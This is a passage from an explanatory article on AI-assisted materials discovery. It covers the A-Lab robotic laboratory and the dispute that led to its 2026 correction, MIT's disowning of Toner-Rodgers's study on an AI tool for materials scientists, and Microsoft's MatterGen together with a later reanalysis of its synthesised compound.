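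People also did the AI research within the project. The network that works from formulas alone was useless at first. Merchant and colleagues traced the problem to its training data, in which the energy recorded for a formula was often not that of its most stable structure. They generated a new set of energies by random search and kept only formulas for which at least ten attempts had succeeded. This cut the error from 0.060 to 0.040 eV per atom, which made the 33% hit rate possible. GNoME's networks had no part in that diagnosis. They predict the energy of a crystal or a formula, and cannot read papers, identify problems in their data or propose changes to their training.

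## A-Lab: a robotic laboratory that made predicted compounds

GNoME calculated which compounds should be stable but did not make them. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, a team led by Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder built the A-Lab to make predicted compounds. Its software picks the recipes, its robots mix and heat the powders, and other programs identify the product and start another attempt if the yield is poor. The A-Lab is a self-driving laboratory, in which software chooses the next experiment from earlier results and machines carry it out. When Berkeley Lab announced the project, it said the A-Lab could process 50 to 100 times as many samples a day as a person.

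In November 2023 the team reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Other chemists soon disputed the result, mostly questioning what the powders contained and whether anyone had made those compounds before. In January 2026 the team corrected the count to 36 out of 57 and withdrew the word "novel".

### One cycle of the laboratory

To choose targets, a program started with the entries that the Materials Project marked "theoretical" in October 2022 and kept those on or very near the hull. It discarded compounds that had only one or two elements or contained radioactive, toxic or very rare ones, as well as classes that are hard to handle, such as sulfides. It also removed every composition listed in a standard handbook or in a set of syntheses that software had extracted from more than 24,000 publications. This left 432 candidates. The A-Lab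 works in open air, so the program removed those likely to react with oxygen, carbon dioxide or water, which left 146. People chose the final targets by checking which starting powders they could easily get.

For each target, software proposes up to five recipes based on 33,343 published syntheses. Szymanski and colleagues use MgNi(PO₃)₄, a magnesium nickel phosphate, as an example. The first recipe combined the most common sources of magnesium, nickel and phosphorus: MgO, NiO and NH₄H₂PO₄. For the second, a model searched the published syntheses for a similar compound made from different powders and found BaMg₂(PO₄)₂. Chemists had made it from BaCO₃, MgO and (NH₄)₂HPO₄, so another model replaced the barium source with NiO. Three more recipes came from less similar compounds. A further model predicted a temperature for each recipe, and the software averaged the five and rounded the result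 to 900 °C so all the samples could share a furnace.

A robotic arm then doses the powders, and a mixer spins them with ethanol and ceramic balls for nine minutes. After the slurry dries in its crucible, a second arm loads it into one of four furnaces, each holding up to eight samples. The furnace heats slowly to 300 °C, which gives phosphate powders time to react before they evaporate, then heats faster to the chosen temperature and holds it for four hours. A third arm takes the cooled sample to be ground and then to an X-ray diffractometer for an eight-minute scan.

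Two programs interpret the diffraction pattern. One is a neural network, trained afresh for each target on simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds that contain its elements. DFT overestimates the volume of crystals by about 4% on average, which shifts the peaks in the simulated patterns, so the team first used other models to correct the target's volume. The network analyses each pattern 100 times with a random half of its connections switched off, and its answer is the compound it identifies most often.

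The other program automates Rietveld refinement. Szymanski and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reducing the mismatch between the calculated and measured patterns. They trained it on eight patterns, all from samples of Li₂MnO₃, and tested it on three mixtures of Li₂CO₃ and MnO₂. A-Lab's targets, however, covered 33 elements and 40 structure types. The program could adjust the size of the unit cell, the share of each compound, and the size and strain of the grains. It could not change which atoms sat on which sites, so it could not test whether two metals were mixed.

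If the target makes up more than half of the sample, the laboratory moves on. If not, a search algorithm called ARROWS3 designs the next experiments.

### How the search improved a recipe

The best example is CaFe₂P₂O₉, the calcium iron phosphate whose two reaction routes showed earlier why intermediates matter. The literature models proposed four mixtures, each containing a calcium source, an iron oxide and an ammonium phosphate. At 1,100 °C all four gave glassy samples with little of the target, probably because they had melted. ARROWS3 reran the same mixtures at 800 °C to identify the intermediates, and all four turned into Ca₃(PO₄)₂ and FePO₄.

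The algorithm assumes that solid powders react two at a time, because reactions begin where two grains touch. It recorded five such reactions from the four samples, including one in which Fe₂O₃ and (NH₄)₂HPO₄ form FePO₄. It then used energies from the Materials Project to calculate that the reaction of Ca₃(PO₄)₂ and FePO₄ to form the target would release only 0.008 eV per atom.

ARROWS3 next proposed two mixtures, each with a pair of powders that it had not yet seen react. The one with Fe₂O₃ and NH₄H₂PO₄ went the same way as the first four. The one with Fe₃O₄ and (NH₄)₂HPO₄ produced peaks at 800 °C that matched no known compound, and at 900 °C it contained a new intermediate, CaFe₃P₃O₁₃. The remaining step was

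2 CaFe₃P₃O₁₃ + CaO → 3 CaFe₂P₂O₉

and it would release 0.077 eV per atom, nearly ten times as much as before. At 1,000 °C the target made up 75% of the sample, and the search stopped after 13 samples in all. The 70% improvement in yield that Szymanski and colleagues report is presumably in percentage points, since the first samples contained so little of the target.

The algorithm tried the successful mixture because it had no record of how those two powders react, not because it predicted this route. The mixture happened to form a useful intermediate, and the energies then showed that the route was worth following to a higher temperature. This is a sensible way to search, and a patient chemist with the same tables might do much the same.

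Keeping a record of reactions also saves time on targets that will not form. For CaTiNiP₂O₉ there were 18 possible mixtures and four temperatures, or 72 experiments. The A-Lab's records already showed that Ca(OH)₂ turns into CaO below 700 °C, so it could skip every mixture containing Ca(OH)₂, which left 48 experiments. It soon determined that these would all end in one of two sets of intermediates that did not react further, so it stopped work on the target without running most of them. Over the whole campaign it recorded 88 such reactions.

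### Results of the 17 days

The corrected results for the 57 targets are as follows.

| Outcome | Targets |
|---|---|
| Made | 36 |
| Inconclusive from X-ray diffraction | 4 |
| Not made: reaction too slow | 11 |
| Not made: error in the computed energies | 3 |
| Not made: a starting powder evaporated | 1 |
| Not made: the sample melted and cooled to a glass | 1 |
| Not made: not the most stable option even in the calculation | 1 |

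A-Lab made 63% of its target compounds, but only 30% of the 353 recipes it tried produced their target. The robots ran about 21 recipes a day, so a failed attempt took little time and the lab could try another recipe.

Of the 36 successes, 30 came from recipes that the literature models proposed by imitating published chemistry. Active learning, the stage in which ARROWS3 chose new experiments, found better routes for nine targets, including six that previously had no yield. The literature recipes worked more often when the published compound they copied closely resembled the target.

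Szymanski and colleagues retried the 11 slow reactions by hand, using higher temperatures or regrinding. Two worked, producing Y₃Ga₃In₂O₁₂ and Mg₃NiO₄, which would raise the success rate to 67%. The paper describes these as minor changes to the laboratory's procedure, which is fair as far as the equipment goes, but the other nine reactions still failed.

The paper also concludes from the high success rate that calculations can effectively identify compounds that chemists can make. Properly testing this would have required a comparison group of similar compounds further above the hull.

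### The critique

Soon after the paper appeared, Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, wrote on X that it had "very serious problems". Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then offered to work with him on a full analysis (Chemistry World, 2024). Leeman and colleagues published the resulting critique in *PRX Energy* in March 2024. They praised the robotics and the choice of recipes but concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

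They examined 43 claimed products, the original 41 and the two made after people intervened. They counted four kinds of error in the 36 that were supposed to be more than half target material. These are not the same 36 as the successes in the corrected paper. Many had more than one error, and only CaFe₂P₂O₉ had none.

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
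| The structure in the refinement is not the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence that the metals are ordered as predicted | 24 |
| Correctly identified, but already in the literature | 3 |

The most common problem was disorder. In two thirds of the cases, Leeman and colleagues thought the A-Lab had probably made a known disordered compound rather than the ordered version the Materials Project had predicted. For example, Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two rescued by hand, lacks the diffraction peak near 21° that would appear if magnesium and nickel occupied separate sites. The size of its unit cell also fits a random mixture of the two metals, a kind of material chemists have studied for decades. The cell edge is 4.214 Å in magnesium oxide, 4.172 Å in nickel oxide and 4.203 Å in the sample. The sample is therefore about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide, as expected if nickel replaced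 a quarter of the magnesium atoms in magnesium oxide.

In other cases, the diffraction pattern could not show whether the elements were ordered or mixed. The target Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ has tin and antimony on separate sites, but the two elements differ by only one electron, so the calculated patterns of the ordered and mixed versions are almost identical. The mixed version is related to Naples yellow, an ancient pigment. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the peak that would reveal ordering lies at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans began at 10°.

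Some objections went further and disputed which elements the crystals contained. The A-Lab reported K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃, but Leeman and colleagues could account for its diffraction pattern with a mixture of chromium oxide and K₂Ti₂(PO₄)₃, a known compound without chromium. For Ba₂ZrSnO₆, their best fit was 44% BaSnO₃ by weight, 21% of a known compound with the target's composition, and two leftover starting powders.

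Leeman and colleagues accepted three compounds as correctly made, MnAgO₂, Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂ and CaFe₂P₂O₉, and found the X-ray data convincing only for the last. They put the A-Lab's success rate at 3 out of 58, or 5%. Other chemists had already reported all three compounds, so Leeman and colleagues counted no new discoveries.

They explain that a single score for the fit doesn't show whether the model is right. A missing peak and a slightly wrong peak shape can worsen the score by the same amount, but the missing peak may prove that the compound isn't there. The A-Lab's refinement program only had to improve the score. Palgrave told Chemistry World that the result was at "completely novice human level".

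The critique also has limits. Leeman and colleagues traced the curves from the published plots, which they acknowledge gives poorer data than the originals. They didn't refit all 43 patterns or claim that their fits are the best possible. Even if known compounds can explain a pattern, the target could still be present, though the burden of proof lies with whoever claims a new material. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not involved, agreed that the software had overlooked mixing, but still thought the approach "worthy of high-level publication".

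### Ceder's reply and the 2026 correction

Ceder answered Palgrave on LinkedIn in December 2023. He posted additional data that, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, supported the claim that the samples contained the right elements. He wrote that "a human can perform a higher-quality refinement on these samples", but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do without such help. This answers the complaint about the quality of the fits better than the complaint about the conclusion. The original paper reported 41 novel compounds, and that claim depended on the identifications, whether a person or a machine made them.

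The formal correction came on 19 January 2026. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, made three changes:

- They removed one target, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data by mistake. This reduced 41 successes out of 58 to 40 out of 57.
- They refined all the patterns again by hand, and reviewers checked this work. It confirmed 36 of the 40 and left four inconclusive, because known compounds could explain those patterns as well.
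- They stated that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. The paper's title had been *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, and "novel" became "inorganic".

Dairaghi puts the misattribution rate at 12%, apparently counting all five compounds that the team dropped. A better figure for the machine's identifications is 4 out of 40, or 10%, and those four are unproven rather than known to be wrong.

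The new definition of novelty is weak, but it still led to the removal of Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈. Leeman and colleagues had traced the same composition to a 1970 paper, which alone would not have disqualified it under the new definition.

### How both sides can be right

Much of the difference between the success rates of 36 out of 57 and 3 out of 58 comes from how each side counts disorder. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces the target "or a partially disordered version" of it, with the same composition and basic structure. Under this rule, Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ is a success. Both sides can agree on what the A-Lab made and that its software identified it correctly, and still disagree about whether it was the predicted material. The material it made was certainly not new, because in 1986 chemists reported Pb₂SnSbO₆.₅, which has the same elements in the same ratio.

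The A-Lab's rule is reasonable for testing whether a robot can plan and carry out the synthesis of a given composition. It is too lenient for testing whether the calculations predict real crystals, because the energy that put the target on the hull was calculated for the ordered structure. Leeman and colleagues note that ordered and disordered versions can differ greatly in their magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties, so a useful property predicted for the ordered version may not hold for the disordered one.

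Some of the disagreement remains. Szymanski and colleagues report that in all 36 successes they could fit the pattern only by including the target, whereas Leeman and colleagues had fitted several of the original patterns without it. The later analysis used the original measurements and went through peer review, so it deserves more weight on what the samples contained.

The corrected supplement also contains the best evidence on novelty, a table of any earlier reports for each target. Szymanski and colleagues found the same or a closely related composition in the literature for 44 of the 57 targets, and nothing for the other 13. The A-Lab made at least 32 of the 44 targets with an earlier report and at most four of the 13 without one.

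This gap suggests that the 63% overstates how well the laboratory would do on compounds that nobody has made. We know a practical route exists for any compound that someone has already made. When a stable compound should form from a simple mixture of common oxides but no one has reported it, it may be hard to make, or the calculation may be wrong. The numbers are small, and the team did not design the experiment to make this comparison, but it is the one that matters for anyone who hopes to make the compounds on a list like GNoME's.

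The four possible exceptions are CaNi(PO₃)₄, KBaGdWO₆, KBaPrWO₆ and Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄. Leeman and colleagues disputed the identification of all four, not just whether they were disordered. They called the fits for the two tungsten compounds meaningless, and noted that the expected pattern for CaNi(PO₃)₄ is almost the same as that of Ni₂(PO₃)₄, which contains no calcium. The strongest claim to a discovery may instead be CaFe₂P₂O₉, which seems to have been missing from the literature when the A-Lab team submitted its paper. A paper by mineralogists describing it as a new natural mineral, crocobelonite, came out afterwards, in 2023.

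### What people did

The machines ran for 17 days with little help, but people did a good deal of work before, during and after. They wrote the filters for choosing targets and picked the final list. They filled the powder bottles, loaded the crucibles and vials, and cleaned the sample holders when the supply ran out. They also dealt with faults, which ended about 3.9% of operations on average over a year and a half and 2,455 samples, though the rate fell over time. Of these faults, 89% were mechanical, such as a robotic arm failing to pick something up. A fault pauses the affected station until someone intervenes, usually by following prepared instructions, while the other stations keep running. About 0.5% of the samples were lost to broken crucibles.

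The analysis needed people with more expertise. When the automated refinement fitted a pattern badly and the team suspected disorder, they switched by hand to a disordered version of the target. Later they refined every pattern manually, looked for known compounds that could account for the peaks, and searched the literature for earlier reports. This later work didn't affect the A-Lab's choices, so its search for recipes was still autonomous, but the published count of successes depends on the human reanalysis.

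Running the laboratory required less reliable analysis than supporting the paper's claims. To choose the next recipe, the software only needs to identify roughly which compound makes up most of the sample, and Szymanski and colleagues argue that it usually did so correctly. A mistake does more harm when the software wrongly detects the target, because the search then stops and no later experiment exposes the error.

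The correction came almost 26 months after the paper and more than 22 months after the critique in *PRX Energy*. Most of that time probably went to correspondence and review, since refitting 40 patterns does not take two years. In the meantime, the original numbers spread. A January 2026 review article, *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials*, still credits the A-Lab with 41 novel compounds and a 71% success rate. Even the corrected paper still has the old figures in the one-line summary below its abstract.

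Leeman and colleagues warned that if human analysis is the slowest step, a robotic laboratory "may not move faster than a traditional one". The warning is too pessimistic about the A-Lab's search for recipes, which ran 353 experiments in less than three weeks, but it does apply to any discovery claim based on the results. The A-Lab team has since published a new version of its diffraction software that, according to Dairaghi, sends ambiguous patterns to a human expert.

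## The disowned study of AI in an industrial materials laboratory

The GNoME and A-Lab results concern what software predicted and what robots made, and neither shows whether a laboratory of working scientists produces more with such a tool. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) disowned a paper that had appeared to answer that question, along with its data. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a second-year doctoral student in economics at MIT, reported that a large US company had given its materials scientists an AI tool in random order, and that they discovered 44% more materials with it. Because the university disowned the data, these figures are not evidence, and they matter now only because so many people relied on them.

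### The experiment as Toner-Rodgers described it

The unnamed company supposedly had 1,018 scientists in 221 teams working to discover metals, ceramics, polymers and biomaterials. It introduced the tool in three waves about six months apart, beginning in May 2022, and chose at random which teams went first. Teams still waiting for the tool served as the comparison group. The random order was the main attraction of the design because, when teams choose for themselves, the most ambitious ones tend to adopt a new tool first, and their higher output then looks like an effect of the tool.

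The tool was a set of graph neural networks, like GNoME, but it worked in the opposite direction. A scientist would enter the properties a product needed, and the networks would propose compounds to match.

Toner-Rodgers estimated the tool's effect, δ, with a standard regression, y = α + ω + δD + ε. y is a team's output in a given month, α is that team's usual output, and ω is whatever raised or lowered every team's output that month. D changes from 0 to 1 once the team has had the tool long enough for it to matter, δ is the extra output that comes with the tool, and ε is noise.

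The definitions in the body of the paper are narrower than some of the phrases in its abstract:

| Claim (disowned) | What the text counts |
|---|---|
| 44% more materials | Compounds that the company added to an internal database as viable for products |
| 39% more patent filings | Applications, not granted patents |
| 17% more "product innovation" | Prototypes, none of them yet on sale |
| Output of top researchers "nearly doubles" | 81% more materials among the most productive tenth of scientists |
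| Little benefit for the bottom third | Materials discovered, by the scientist's earlier output |

Toner-Rodgers also offered an explanation for the uneven gains. He used a language model to sort more than 1.6 million entries from the scientists' task logs into generating ideas, judging candidates and running experiments. He claimed that the materials discovery tool had automated 57% of the idea-generation tasks, so scientists spent more of their time choosing among its suggestions. Those with good judgment picked the promising compounds, while the others wasted effort testing bad ones. Differences in judgment supposedly accounted for more than 80% of the variation in gains.

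### Why so many people cited it

A randomised trial can show how much a tool adds to research, whereas a list of predicted crystals can't, because nobody knows what the same scientists would have found without the tool. Toner-Rodgers's trial also seemed to follow the compounds through to patents and prototypes. He appeared to have taken the critics seriously, quoting Cheetham and Seshadri's finding of "scant evidence" for useful new compounds in GNoME's list and arguing that this was why companies had to pair such tools with scientists who could sift the output.

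News of the study spread within weeks. The economics blog Marginal Revolution posted the abstract that November in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024). *A firm randomly assigned its scientists AI* (2024), a news story in *Nature*, followed on 3 December. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who blogs about innovation, drew on a *Wall Street Journal* article of 29 December. Two of MIT's best-known economists praised the work to the press. Daron Acemoglu, who had just won the Nobel prize in economics, called it "fantastic", and David Autor said he was "floored".

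The European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, then referred to the study in documents listed in Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. The documents date from spring 2025, weeks before MIT's announcement. One is about the transformative power of AI, and the other is about how generative AI is changing work.

Forecasts of AI-driven research also drew on the study. *The case for AGI by 2030* (Todd, 2025), an article for 80,000 Hours, cited the gain of about 80% among top researchers as a sign that AI was already contributing to science. A computational physicist objected online that this figure covered only the best scientists, that the gain in prototypes was much smaller, and that the tool was a specialised network, not a language model. Todd replied that the smaller gains still sounded meaningful. Both took the data to be real, although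 the physicist worked in a neighbouring field and had already said that the paper needed a materials scientist's input.

### How MIT disowned the paper

According to Futurism, which relays the *Wall Street Journal*'s account, a computer scientist questioned the study in January 2025. Acemoglu and Autor, whom Toner-Rodgers had thanked in a footnote, took their concerns to MIT, which began a confidential review in early February.

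MIT published the outcome on 16 May 2025 in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025). The university's disciplinary committee wrote that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. MIT had told Toner-Rodgers to withdraw the paper from arXiv, the server that hosts it, but he had not, so the university asked arXiv to mark it as withdrawn. It also contacted *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where he had submitted the paper. Acemoglu and Autor added that the findings "should not be relied on in academic or public discussions".

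Student privacy law prevents MIT from disclosing what its review found. In its statement, MIT refers to "the effects of misconduct" and says that the author has left the university, but it does not specify the misconduct. No official account therefore establishes whether the company's experiment took place in some form or someone invented the whole dataset.

Some of those who had written about the study corrected their coverage. Wladawsky-Berger added a postscript, and Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025), an April article that had mentioned the study, now opens with an editor's note.

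Forecasters who raised their estimates because of the study should return to their earlier ones, but not go lower, because unreliable data is no evidence that AI tools fail. The study also can't support its more reassuring conclusion, that human judgment becomes more valuable as AI generates more ideas. Support for that conclusion has to come from GNoME and the A-Lab alone, where people had to decide which predictions and identifications to believe.

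### What readers could have noticed

On the day of MIT's statement, Ben Shindel, who trained in materials science, listed the paper's warning signs in *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, published in The BS Detector. He first argued that very few US firms could employ more than a thousand people to discover materials, let alone divide them fairly evenly between metals, ceramics, polymers and biomaterials. He could think of 3M, DuPont, Dow and Corning, but none fitted well. He also asked why a company would run a large trial on its own staff and then hand the data to a single student instead of publishing the results.

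The materials science was also odd. Toner-Rodgers said he had measured each compound's novelty by comparing its atomic structure with more than 150,000 known ones. This is hard even for specialists, and he gave few details. Shindel noticed that the resulting distribution looked much like one in an earlier paper about drugs, where such a shape makes more sense. The quality scores were based on properties such as the refractive index, but a company would also care a great deal about durability, cost and ease of manufacture.

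The paper's percentages also seem inconsistent. Toner-Rodgers wrote that the novelty measure works only for crystals, which made up 64% of the materials. But only 51% of the scientists worked on metals, ceramics or glasses, and glasses are not crystals. A good share of the crystals would have had to come from people working on polymers and biomaterials, who have little reason to make the kind of inorganic crystal he used for comparison.

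Shindel thought the results were too clean, because almost every test was statistically significant and in the expected direction. But some of the results are not as significant as reported. For example, the table on material quality marks an effect of 0.0014 as significant, although its standard error is 0.008. An effect normally has to be about twice its standard error to be significant, and this one is less than a fifth of it. The figure may be a misprint for 0.014, but even that would fall short of the significance level claimed.

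The table behind the claim about judgment has a more serious fault. Toner-Rodgers scored each scientist's skill at generating ideas and at judging them, and set the average of each score to zero. In a regression of this form, the coefficient on access to the tool is therefore the average effect across all the scientists. That coefficient is 0.0015, with a standard error about ten times as large. He read the other coefficients in the table as percentage points, so that 0.148 meant 14.8 points. On the same reading, the tool's average effect was 0.15%, which is inconsistent with a headline gain of 44%.

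The 44% figure also comes from the last five months of the data, February to June 2024, when the random order no longer provided a comparison. The third wave of teams would have received the tool around May 2023, and Toner-Rodgers claimed that the effect on discoveries appeared within five or six months, so every team should have been showing it by February 2024. A regression can still produce an estimate by using each team's earlier output, but it no longer compares teams that have the tool with teams that don't.

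None of this proves fabrication, because honest papers also contain misprints and weak designs. Shindel infers that the data were probably invented, but acknowledges that he could be wrong. The paper had reached the "revise and resubmit" stage at the journal, and he suspects it would have passed peer review because the economists reading it were unlikely to catch errors about materials. Robert Palgrave, the chemist who had challenged the A-Lab's results, was sceptical of the paper's treatment of novelty when it first came out.

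### The field evidence that remains

Publication records provide evidence that does not depend on a single company's data. A team led by James Evans at the University of Chicago, with colleagues in China, analysed more than 41 million papers from the past 40 years, as Chemistry World reported in *AI research tools benefit individual scientists but may slow scientific progress*. Scientists who used AI published more papers and received more citations than those who did not, but AI use may have narrowed research towards the topics with the most data.

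The first finding does not show that AI caused the extra output. Suppose 10 scientists in a group of 100 publish six papers a year, the other 90 publish two, and a new tool has no effect on anybody's output. If half of the productive scientists adopt the tool but only a tenth of the others do, the 14 adopters will average 3.4 papers a year and the 86 non-adopters 2.2. The adopters publish about 50% more, entirely because a larger share of them were already productive. Comparing the same scientists before and after adoption helps, but people often take up a new method when they win a grant or join a larger group, and either can raise output by itself.

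Papers and citations are also an imperfect measure of discovery. Citations of the famous GNoME and A-Lab papers count in full however many of the crystals turn out to be real or new. Over 40 years, "AI" has meant everything from small neural networks to language models, so an average over all of them is a poor guide to what systems that run whole research projects will do.

The narrowing is harder to dismiss as a matter of who adopts AI, since it concerns what scientists as a group choose to study. Toner-Rodgers had addressed the related worry that AI leads scientists to search where data are plentiful, and concluded that in materials science the tool made discoveries more novel instead. His paper has since been disowned, so that conclusion can't be relied on. GNoME's list, most of which came from swapping elements in known crystals, is a reason to take the worry seriously.

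A real randomised trial could measure the effect on individual output, as researchers have done with software developers. The design that Toner-Rodgers described would be a reasonable starting point if the company kept some teams without the tool until the end and let outsiders examine the data. Chemists would also have to check the discoveries, as they did for the A-Lab. Even then, a trial inside one company would be unlikely to detect the narrowing of research that Chemistry World described, because every scientist in the trial could become more productive while the field concentrated on fewer topics.

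## MatterGen: generating crystals to order

Software that starts from the wanted properties, as Toner-Rodgers described, does exist. Materials scientists call this approach inverse design. Its best-known example is MatterGen, a model from Microsoft Research. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) introduced it in *Nature* in January. GNoME's networks only sorted candidates, but MatterGen's network generates the crystal structure itself, and a user can ask for a particular stiffness, magnetism or set of elements. Microsoft announced it as a "new paradigm" that would take the search beyond known materials.

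### From noise to a crystal

MatterGen is a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. It learned from 607,683 computed crystals with up to 20 atoms in the unit cell, taken from the Materials Project and from Alexandria, another database of calculations. During training, a program damages each crystal in many small random steps, in three ways at once:

- Atom types: at each step, every atom has a small chance of losing its identity and becoming a blank. By the end, all the atoms are blanks.
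- Positions: each atom moves a random distance, and an atom that leaves the cell on one side re-enters on the other. By the end, it is equally likely to be anywhere. The program records positions as fractions of the cell's edges, so the same random step would move an atom further in a large cell. To correct for this, it divides the step size by the cube root of the number of atoms.
- The cell: its shape and size drift towards a random box that is, on average, a cube with a typical density of atoms.

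The network learns to undo this damage one step at a time. To generate a crystal, the program places atoms with no assigned element at random in a random cell, then applies the network repeatedly until the structure is clean. An earlier diffusion model, CDVAE, fixed the cell before it moved the atoms, so it could not correct a bad first guess at the cell. MatterGen adjusts the cell and the atoms' positions and elements together.

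This base model produces crystals of every kind. To make it generate crystals with a requested property, Zeni and colleagues added small adapter layers and trained it further on crystals for which that property was known. For stiffness, they had only about 5,000 such crystals. During generation, the network makes one prediction with the requested value and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference between them to push the result towards the requested value.

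### Stable, unique and new

Zeni and colleagues score a model by the share of its outputs that are stable, unique and new, or SUN. An output is stable if its DFT energy is no more than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull computed from 850,384 reference crystals. It is unique if it matches nothing else the same method has generated, and new if it matches nothing in the reference set.

MatterGen scored 39%, more than twice the score of earlier models. Part of that lead came from its larger training set. When Zeni and colleagues trained an earlier model, DiffCSP, on the same data, it scored 33%. The stability limit is also generous, at ten times the A-Lab's margin for its targets. Of 1,024 generated crystals, 75% were within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull, but only 3% lay below it.

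The definition of a new crystal changed during peer review. The first version of the paper counted a crystal as new if it was not in the reference databases. In the journal's published *Peer Review File*, an anonymous referee cited Leeman and colleagues' critique of the A-Lab and called this definition "certainly not enough". The referee also pointed out that nobody had made any of the crystals. In response, Zeni and colleagues added 117,652 disordered ICSD entries to the reference set, wrote a new matching algorithm and had one of the compounds made.

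According to the supplement to *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, the algorithm first compares two ordered crystals with a standard tool. If they don't match, it identifies elements that could replace each other, meaning that their electronegativities differ by no more than 1 and their atomic radii by less than 30%. It then mixes those elements at random over their sites and compares the crystals again. Two crystals that differ only in how they arrange, say, gold and silver therefore count as the same material.

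This lowered the overall score from 44% to 39%, but some tasks changed much more. The number of new crystals from a request for strong magnetism fell from 248 to 59. Of ten magnetic crystals the team picked at random, eight were iron–cobalt alloys, a well-known family of magnets, with the atoms in one particular order.

### A request for 200 gigapascals

For the laboratory test, Zeni and colleagues chose the bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a solid resists compression from all sides. A solid with a bulk modulus of 200 gigapascals (GPa) loses about 1% of its volume under a pressure of 2 GPa. They asked MatterGen for 8,192 crystals at each of four values (50, 100, 150 and 200 GPa) and excluded 27 elements that were toxic, expensive or hard to handle. They then reduced the list in stages.

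| Stage | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| Generated | 32,768 |
| Contains oxygen, because oxides are easier to make | 7,919 |
| Within 0.05 eV per atom of the hull, by a fast approximate model | 2,196 |
| Not a duplicate and not in the reference set | 551 |
| No vibration that would make the crystal fall apart | 119 |
| Within 0.03 eV per atom of the hull, by DFT | 75 |
| Chosen by experts | 4 |
| Made | 1 |

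Three of the four syntheses failed. LaMoO₄ gave no diffraction peaks, and the mixture for Mn₃NiO₆ turned into a known oxide, Mn₂NiO₄. Cr₂MoO₆ gave no peaks at 750 °C and lost molybdenum at 900 °C. A referee noticed that chemists had made Cr₂MoO₆ in 1978, under high pressure. It had passed the novelty check because the ICSD doesn't list it.

The fourth candidate, TaCr₂O₆, came from the request for 200 GPa. The chemists ground chromium and tantalum oxide powders together, heated them at 1,200 °C for 12 hours, pressed the product into pellets and heated the pellets at 1,500 °C for another 36 hours. Zeni and colleagues concluded that the main product had the predicted composition and basic structure, except that tantalum and chromium shared sites at random.

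Zeni and colleagues measured the material's stiffness by pressing a diamond tip into a pellet at four places. This gives Young's modulus, Y, the resistance to stretching or squeezing in one direction. They converted it to the bulk modulus with K = Y / [3(1 − 2ν)], where ν (Poisson's ratio) describes how much a material bulges sideways when squeezed. The four results were 141, 154, 167 and 169 GPa. They took the highest as their best estimate, because pores in the pellet would lower the others, and reported a value within 20% of the requested 200 GPa. The highest is 16% below the request, but the average, 158 GPa, is 21% below.

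The conversion also relies on ν = 0.30, which the team took from DFT calculations. A true value of 0.28 would lower the best estimate to 153 GPa, and 0.32 would raise it to 187 GPa. Even the lower figure is far above the 50 to 60 GPa that is most common among computed compounds, so MatterGen did produce a stiff material when asked for one.

A broader check was computational. Of the 32,768 crystals, 101 matched ICSD compounds missing from MatterGen's training data. The bulk moduli that DFT calculated for 95 of them differed from the requested value by 23 GPa on average. This is better evidence than a single synthesis that MatterGen can generate crystals with a requested stiffness, although the stiffness values are again calculated.

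### Juelsholt's reanalysis

*Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026), published in *Materials Horizons* in April, disputed the sample's composition and novelty. Juelsholt, a chemist at Humboldt University in Berlin, reanalysed the diffraction data that Zeni and colleagues had posted online, and praised them for posting it.

The reported compound, Ta₁/₃Cr₂/₃O₂, has the same structure as rutile, a common titanium oxide mineral. So does Ta₁/₂Cr₁/₂O₂, which chemists described in 1971 and another group solved the structure of in 1972. The oxygen atoms seem to lean in opposite directions in the two structures, but turning one structure by 90° makes them agree to within the measurement error. The unit cells differ by 0.04% in width and 0.6% in height, which small differences in composition and measurement could explain.

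Juelsholt then refitted the pattern starting from the known compound. He found that the main phase was Ta₀.₄₃Cr₀.₅₇O₂ and that chromium oxide made up 10% of the sample by weight, compared with the 2% Zeni and colleagues had found. The mismatch score fell from 3.6 to 1.5 (a perfect fit scores 1). He traced the disagreement to the original refinement's value for how far atoms vibrate. It was set to zero, which is physically impossible, and a wrong value distorts the estimated proportions of the elements. His own fit needed a correction for an instrument whose details the paper doesn't give, so he says his composition may also be wrong and suggests measuring the sample again.

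The starting powders, which contained two chromium atoms for every tantalum atom, provide an independent check. If 10% of the final sample is chromium oxide, a mass balance gives a composition of about Ta₀.₄₀Cr₀.₆₀O₂ for the rest. Any chromium that evaporated at 1,500 °C would bring this closer to Juelsholt's figure. With 2% chromium oxide, the same calculation gives Ta₀.₃₄Cr₀.₆₆O₂, as Zeni and colleagues reported. The dispute therefore depends mostly on how much chromium oxide is in the sample.

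A referee had already questioned the formula TaCr₂O₆ because it would require half of the chromium to have an unusual charge of +4. The normal charges, +5 for tantalum and +3 for chromium, balance exactly in Ta₁/₂Cr₁/₂O₂. Zeni and colleagues tested the sample with X-ray photoelectron spectroscopy, which measures the charges of atoms near a surface, and found both kinds of chromium. But Juelsholt's composition also requires about a quarter of the chromium to be +4, so this result doesn't settle which formula is right.

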